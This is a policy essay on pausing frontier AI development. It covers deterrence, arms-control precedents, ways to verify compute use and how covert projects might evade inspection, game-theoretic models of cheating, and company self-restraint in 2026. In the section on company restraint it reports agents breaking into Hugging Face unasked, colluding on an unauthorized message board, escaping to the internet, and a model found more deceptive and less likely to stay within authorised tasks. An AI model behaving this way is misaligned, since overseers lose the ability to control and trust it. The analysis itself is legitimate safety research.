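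- **Everyone has to believe in it already.** A government that doesn't expect an attack won't be deterred, and it may not know how much progress would provoke one. A nuclear strike is easy to recognise, while a dangerous level of AI is a matter of opinion.
- **It may encourage worse AI.** States would want systems that are good at fighting rivals and gaining power over them, which are bad habits to train into an AI that people hope to align.

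Other critics include David Abecassis of MIRI, who argued that the plan would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

The unilateralist's curse makes the problem worse. If several states can each strike a suspected project, the first to strike will tend to be the one that most overestimates the threat. MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness, because it allows any single member to take Protective Actions. The AI Futures Project's mutually assured compute destruction would at least not require bombs.

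Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a race would also raise the risk of war, and they leave open which course is more dangerous. I think sabotage could gain some time or support an agreement, but would be a poor replacement for one. An agreement can define cheating in advance, and without that definition, threats are likely to lead rivals to misunderstand each other.

### What happened when rivals agreed before

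Rivals have restrained dangerous technologies in the past, with very different results.

| Agreement | What the parties restrained | How long it lasted | Known cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear limits | Long-range missiles and bombers, and later warheads | From 1972 to February 2026, with gaps | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar. Russia suspended its part in the last treaty in 2023. |
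| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | In force since 1975 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme from the beginning. |
| Montreal Protocol | Making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | In force since 1989 | Smugglers in the 1990s, and factories in eastern China in the 2010s. |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | From July 1974 to February 1975 | None known. |

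**Nuclear arms.** The first limits on American and Soviet arsenals, set in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count with its own satellites. Later treaties added inspections on the ground. New START, which came into force in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and provided for up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

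These treaties lasted for decades between countries with missiles pointed at each other, but they mostly limited the size of arsenals that were already big enough to destroy both countries. A few hundred hidden warheads would not have let either side win a war, so cheating would have gained little, and the other side would have had years to respond. The treaties also didn't prevent either country from building nuclear weapons in the first place, and a halt on superintelligence would have to do something closer to that.

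**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

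The Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated the treaty banning such weapons, is the worst precedent for anyone who hopes that a treaty alone will be enough. It is also a good example of how a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate only if the other does too, can go wrong. The US had given up its biological weapons in 1969 but had no convincing way to prove it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme.

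Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. When factories in eastern China began releasing a banned gas again, scientists detected it in the air and published the finding in 2018, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

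Chemical companies had found substitutes that did much the same job, so the ban cost them fairly little. Nobody could have gained world domination by secretly breaking it. As a precedent for AI, the treaty supports the use of trade restrictions and payments more than it supports optimism that rival powers would keep an agreement.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. As far as anyone knows, no one broke the moratorium.

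The voluntary pause that biologists began in 1974 lasted only seven months, though, and the field was small enough for the leading scientists to know each other. The rules that followed soon came under commercial pressure. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with other laboratories to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the US authorities had not yet approved for such work. Frontier AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists did, so a short voluntary pause would be easier to copy than a long one.

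### Why arms control is rare, and where AI differs

Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the nuclear limits and the Montreal Protocol both relied on terms that the parties could check. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why there aren't more such agreements, when arms races waste so much money. As Katzke and Futerman summarise their answer, inspections must show that a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger its security. Often no level of inspection does both. Inspectors checking for a forbidden weapon, for example, may also learn where the permitted ones are.

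The precedents fit this fairly well. A country can count another's missile silos by satellite without learning how to destroy them. But biological weapons inspectors must enter laboratories, and in 2001 the US rejected a plan for inspections partly because it feared they would expose its defence research and its companies' secrets.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is easiest when a technology's military use is easy to tell from its civilian use, and when it isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that superintelligence meets both, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres unlike those for ordinary AI, and because it doesn't exist yet, so nobody depends on it. They also propose keeping the training of frontier models physically separate from military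 AI, so that inspectors would see less of the military work.

I find this only half convincing. Nobody depends on superintelligence, but the chips that would train it also run the models that companies sell today, and the firms that would build it are the ones selling those models. Inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable businesses in the world. Secrets about algorithms are also unusually easy to steal, because a visitor who learns a better training method gains most of its value just by knowing it.

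*The IAEA Solution* suggests one way to make such a bargain more attractive. A country that is behind can promise not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The sharing stops if the laggard breaks its promise, so the pact can be self-enforcing. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this, since countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power. For AI, the leader could share medical or scientific systems, as long as they did not also help the laggard build a more capable general model.

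AI differs from the precedents in two other ways, which have opposite effects on the incentive to cheat. A state that cheated on a nuclear or biological weapons treaty could expect to control what it built, but one that cheats on an AI treaty might not. A government that takes misalignment seriously therefore has less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had in 1975. However, a government that thinks it has solved alignment would have much more to gain from cheating than any earlier state had, because recursive self-improvement might turn a small secret lead into a decisive one.

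Progress in alignment could therefore weaken an agreement. In the worked example, research that cut q from 0.6 to 0.1 and p from 0.75 to 0.2 would turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would know that the temptation to break the agreement had returned if the research were public, but if one of them made the discovery in secret, the other would go on trusting an agreement that its rival no longer had any reason to keep.

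## Whether cheating could be detected in time

A secret breakthrough would do less harm to an agreement if the other government noticed its use early enough to respond. Inspectors would have to find the chips, work out what they were being used for, and convince their own government while it could still respond.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods and sorts them by how much cooperation they need from the inspected country. A country can use some of them, such as satellite photography, on its own. Others work only if the inspected country admits inspectors or agrees to use special hardware.

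### Finding the chips

The biggest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that no complete public list of data centres exists, and recommends satellite images as one of several checks. An image can show a new building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers.

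*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an early MIRI report, therefore favors tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, because few factories make the chips and new training methods could let many small sites work as one. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, as in MIRI's later draft treaty. They would also count the existing chips that owners declared and install cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments allowed it.

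Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

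### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check whether the jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips were available. If so, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can test the register by rerunning a random sample of the jobs. If they reran one job in a thousand, someone who had disguised 3,000 forbidden jobs would have about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of escaping detection. A large training run split into ordinary-sized jobs would probably need far more than 3,000, so a small sample could be enough.

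The sample is useful only if the records are genuine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 design from MIRI, proposes network taps, devices on the data centre's cables that record what passes between the chips. The operator would commit to these records before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen. Inspectors would then examine the sample in a sealed facility with no outside connection. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart called a computing facility that both countries trusted "a tall order", but the newer design at least removes the need for chips that both trust.

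Secrets could still leak. If data could leave the sealed facility at only a thousand bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years. But a valuable training method may fit on a page, and a spy could send that in under a minute.

A cruder approach is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data freely but send very little outside the group, enough for text answers but not for the huge updates that groups of chips exchange during training. At ten megabytes a second, a single update to a trillion-parameter model could take more than a day to send. However, the developers of the Covenant-72B model compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. If that worked for a trillion-parameter model, the limit would slow training roughly tenfold, which might not be enough.

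A covert project needs skilled staff, who could also provide evidence of it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, but they may be slow. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme 14 years after the treaty banning it came into force.

| Method | What it could show | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
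| Sales and customs records | Who bought the chips | In use, but smugglers get round them |
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Ready, but needs permission |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the staff know | Ready, but needs legal protection for informants |
| Chips that report their location | Whether a chip has moved | Needs more secure chips |
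| Limits on connections | Whether chips could join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Network taps and repeat runs | Which jobs the chips ran | Engineers are planning small demonstrations |
| Tamper-proof processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing the declared job | Needs up to two years of design and testing |

Methods for locating chips are ready, but most methods for showing what the chips are doing still need work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports from a 2026 workshop that engineers could build small but realistic demonstrations of network taps from parts already on sale. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. An agreement signed today would have to begin with cameras and with people counting chips.

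### How much compute could stay hidden

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks the US and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and the countries could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. That estimate assumes the US carries out its side of the plan competently.

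Smuggling can make sales records unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), a research group, used trade records to trace restricted Nvidia chips and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. That would buy fewer than 500 H100s at around $30,000 each.

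This does not refute the 98.5 percent estimate. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by early 2029, so 660,000 would be only 0.3 percent of them. Many smuggled chips are also probably in commercial data centres, which China would have to declare under a deal. But smugglers in the scenario have had three more years to smuggle chips, and the estimate depends on AI companies building as many data centres as the authors expect.

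In one branch of the scenario, China hides the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips under a hydroelectric power station. Without a deal, companies would have used the equivalent of about 100 million for research, 200 times as many. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A reader of the scenario asked why the covert project would need over ten years to do what the open companies could have done in about one. A rough calculation shows how. Suppose the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute makes it twice as fast. With 200 times less compute, the covert project would be about 14 times slower, and a year's work would take 14 years. But if it had 1.5 percent of the world's chips, or three million, the same work would take only about six years. The model behind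 the scenario is more detailed, but the estimate of a decade still looks uncertain.

In a more general reply, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a tiny covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies, with far more compute, to get there in a few months. In that case an agreement is harder to enforce, but the race is also more frightening. This is a good answer to people who would rather race because they fear covert projects, but it doesn't show that an agreement would hold if superintelligence turned out to need little compute.

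### Better algorithms and open-weight models

Hidden chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given model kept falling threefold a year, it would fall roughly eightyfold in four years. A country hiding 1.5 percent of the world's chips could then train a model that would have needed all the world's chips when the deal began.

Progress would probably be slower under an agreement, because researchers find many of these improvements through experiments on large clusters. *Plan A* is also designed so that most progress comes from adding compute, since a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. But Alexander accepts that verification would fail once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, because any country could hide a few clusters of that size. He wants the agreement to achieve its purpose before then.

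Open-weight models make enforcement harder still. A covert project could download one and skip the most expensive part of training. The draft treaty limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, but the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would reach that limit in about ten weeks. People could also apply new methods to old models, so a model that was safe to publish in 2026 might become more dangerous years later.

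Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a secure data centre so that inspectors can monitor every copy. That is impossible for a model that anyone can download. Chip controls would still help, because running millions of copies takes a lot of compute. They would not prevent a small group from using a few copies for something dangerous, such as a cyberattack.

### Who decides that someone has cheated

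Inspectors might find that a data centre had used more power than its register accounted for. The discrepancy could come from a bookkeeping error or a covert project. A government making money from the agreement would have a reason to accept the innocent explanation, and officials who had always opposed it would have a reason to suspect a covert project.

The US has already been lenient about known violations. In 2026 its Commerce Department said companies that had bought controlled computing equipment without a licence could keep operating it until further notice, according to a June brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). The guidance mentioned no new checks by chipmakers to keep their products from reaching Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The government may have had good commercial or diplomatic reasons for this, but a treaty partner would have similar reasons to overlook a violation.

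The AI Futures Project expects human failures of this kind. In its imagined disasters, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve dangerous work because they want their own programme to succeed, and a national leader races ahead and dares the others to respond. Better equipment would make such mistakes harder to excuse but would not prevent them. The public research logs in *Plan A* should help outsiders spot cheating in declared data centres, but not in covert ones, which would publish no logs.

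### How the response window shrinks

Suppose two countries agree to stop improving their AI, and one is slightly ahead. If the country behind cheats, it will eventually catch up. The country ahead has to notice the cheating and restart its own programme before then.

Neither country's AI improves during an honest pause, so the gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep building data centres. A country that starts cheating in the third year can therefore close the gap faster than one that starts in the first, so inspectors have to find the cheating sooner, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth, and a government that understands this will refuse to pay for them.

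Gan models this problem with two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which cuts the catch-up time to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two.

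The rest of the calculation depends on scores that Gan chose to illustrate the problem. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before paying for inspections, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that is caught gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing too. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the expected score for cheating is:

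3.2 − 2.2p

This equals the 2.5 for honesty when p is about 32 percent, so inspections don't have to be very reliable to make cheating worse than honesty on average. But at that rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching 90 percent of cheats in time would take about six times as much inspection and, at Gan's assumed prices, would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

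Each country would accept inspections that lower its payoff by at most 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. With Gan's numbers, that allows enough inspection only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Score for cooperating after paying for inspections | Score for racing |
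|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

At month 18.9, the score for cooperating falls to the same level as the score for racing. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would no longer be worthwhile for them.

Gan also tests what would move this date:

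| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

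Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In the example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. That makes the agreement worth more to both countries, so they will give up more to protect it and have less reason to cheat.

These dates aren't forecasts, because they depend on values Gan assumed for the scores, the price of inspections and the growth of compute. Gan also assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that everyone believes them when they find something. There is better support for the direction of the effect, which is that everyone else has less time to respond if a potential cheat's compute keeps growing.

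### Whether a five-year pause could last

The pause in *Plan A* would last about 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Halving the price of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, which is still too short. However, that figure partly reflects the example's 36-month limit on the pause, because a country that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader was due to restart.

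Under Gan's equations, extended to a longer pause, the agreement would last about 36 months if inspections cost half of what Gan assumes. Near the end of five years, the follower would need only a little over a month to catch up. For the agreement to last until then, inspections would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the leader would have to restart almost at once.

Real inspections might be that cheap. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. In Gan's example, inspections use up 57 percent of the gain from cooperating on the first day. However, neither figure accounts for having to reveal secrets to a rival, which has often been harder to accept in arms control than the expense.

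How fast the window shrinks also depends on whether the cheat's compute grows. Gan's follower secretly uses a research programme that gets more compute every year. Under *Plan A*, new chips would go to inspected data centres, so a covert project would have only the chips it hid at the start, some of which would wear out. The window would then shrink much more slowly, mainly because of better algorithms. A country could still take over its declared data centres and use all its compute, but the other country would notice quickly.

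Gan and the AI Futures Project also measure success differently, so both could be right. Gan counts the cheat as successful once it overtakes the paused leader, while the project estimates that gaining a decisive advantage would take more than a decade. In Gan's example, even a leader that ignores the cheating for all 36 months reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. An agreement could therefore last much longer than 18.9 months if only superintelligence is decisive. But if a few months with slightly better AI are enough to cripple a rival's computer networks, Gan's measure is more relevant.

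Two features of *Plan A* would make a five-year pause harder to sustain. First, it would publish research and let others catch up, which would make the rivals more alike. In Gan's model, if the two countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement can last only 12.4 months. If a six-month lead is enough, it cannot start at all. Second, *Plan A* pauses later than Gan's model, which stops progress when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan assumes that research with the same compute is ten times faster once AI surpasses the best human scientists. A country that cheated near that level could pull ahead much sooner, so inspectors would need to catch it faster than in the main example.

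## How far AI companies have restrained themselves

No international inspectors monitor AI developers yet. The companies still decide most of what they build and release, so their conduct is the best available test of whether responsible developers can restrain AI development.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company stopped. Several instead wrote safety policies that set out what they would do as their models became more dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind.

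Anthropic has since dropped that promise. In its revised policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. That may well be true, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters only when a company has reasons not to stop. Supporters of such policies can reply that these policies also let companies try out precautions that a law might later require, which is useful even if a company changes its mind.

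### From the June appeal to the September pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, which the company thought was leading towards recursive self-improvement.

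Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic offered to pause only if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did the same, and that it made this offer three days after filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore gave up nothing by making the offer. The offer could still help if the race is a stag hunt, because some company has to be the first to say it is willing to hold back.

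In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, though nobody had asked them to. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored. The damage was small, but Amodei noted that some agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

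OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company also isolated its research systems more strictly, monitored models more closely during training and testing, and clarified when staff should escalate a concern. For its new model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it.

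These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in training reached the public internet without permission. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the training did not shut down automatically as planned, and staff took two and a half hours to stop it by hand, according to *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁"踩刹车"背后* (Luo, 2026), a Beijing News report. One monitoring system did not cover the environment where the agent was training. On 26 September OpenAI again paused training and testing of its newest models. By then it had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving, and it expected the full review to take months.

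### What employees and chief scientists asked for

Also in July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition for an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who help decide how fast their companies go. The signatories did not promise to slow down their own companies. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

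OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed with an essay arguing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". On 9 September, Lehane cited the essay and promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough. He said the company should meet certain safety standards even if doing so slowed progress in capability. Axios covered the company's appeals under the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

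OpenAI also had more demand than it could easily supply. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand was so high after the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause frees chips to serve customers, so a company may give up less by pausing when chips are short. This does not show that OpenAI paused to free chips, and the incidents alone gave it sufficient reason to pause.

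At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that The Wall Street Journal had found it more deceptive and worse at staying within authorised tasks. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a nearly finished product after finding a fault in it. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) credits internal researchers with raising the alarm. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

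### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Some employees had stopped believing that their companies would act responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. He called its culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. Bengio's essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, urged others to follow.

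*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gives a reason to stay. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because staff and customers prefer them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

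This strategy probably works for practices that attract talent without slowing a company much, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to work for a long pause, because a company that copied the pause would fall behind any rival that didn't. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason for safety researchers to stay at an AI company, since those who have left cannot fail a model in testing. But the resignations drew public attention that another internal memo would not have. Whether internal testing or public attention matters more depends on how often management listens to the safety staff. If management would overrule them whenever a lot of money was at stake, their presence might mainly make the company look more careful than it is.

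### Anthropic's delay and its two-week wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

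Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step". He wants a law that would make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a qualified agency extend the period substantially.

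If a company finishes a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model for capability work for 46 of those days, while a 60-day wait would mean they always used a model one generation old for that work. Under either wait, they could use the new model for alignment research immediately. But someone would have to judge which research counts as alignment, and work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful to capability researchers.

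The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control. Six 14-day waits would then delay the disaster by 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because fewer than six generations may remain and other progress would continue during each wait. By the same arithmetic, the waits Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months.

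Häggström's larger complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended.

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. If Anthropic's next few models were likely to kill everyone, it would be a poor excuse that a rival might build something similar a few months later. But if careful work can make the risk small, stopping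 could let someone less careful take the lead. The value of careful work is also a reason to wait longer than 14 days, as long as Anthropic keeps its lead, and Amodei's essay does not show that two weeks is the longest it could wait.

### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026)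 in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

They suggest measuring perplexity. In pretraining, a model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A perplexity of 8 means that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words or parts of words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss, which is about 2.08 in this example. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Perplexity lets companies compare models on one scale, even after the models have become too good for the usual tests.

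Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on pretraining loss. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing working code and so on. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models, with these scores on a combined measure of capability:

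| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes Kaplan's two other objections. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as strong. And if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

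The AI Futures Project gives an extreme example of cheating on a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect subtler ones. They also raise the problem that Davidson found in *Plan A*, which is that unused methods would accumulate while the limit held, and someone could steal them or use them all at once.

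Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, since it would delay progress and companies could fix its gaps later. That seems right. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure misses advances outside pretraining, so Kaplan's strongest objection is a reason to add other limits rather than have none. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they may be harder to take. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

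Nobody has agreed to anything yet. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Publishing the loss figures did put the companies at a disadvantage, because it showed competitors how fast each one was progressing. Pachocki acknowledged this disadvantage, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

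### What outsiders could check

An AI company's promise is better evidence of restraint when keeping it requires the company to give something up, and better still when outsiders can see whether the company has kept it.

| Step | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer to pause | None unless rivals agreed | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Lost research time, though OpenAI gave no figure | Little beyond its own account |
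| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales and some weeks of delay | That the model did not come out, but not the full test results |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks, and the work of over 100 staff | Embedded evaluators could check it, but the public cannot |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without the newest model's help on capabilities | The same |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | None until companies agree on a limit | Nothing yet |
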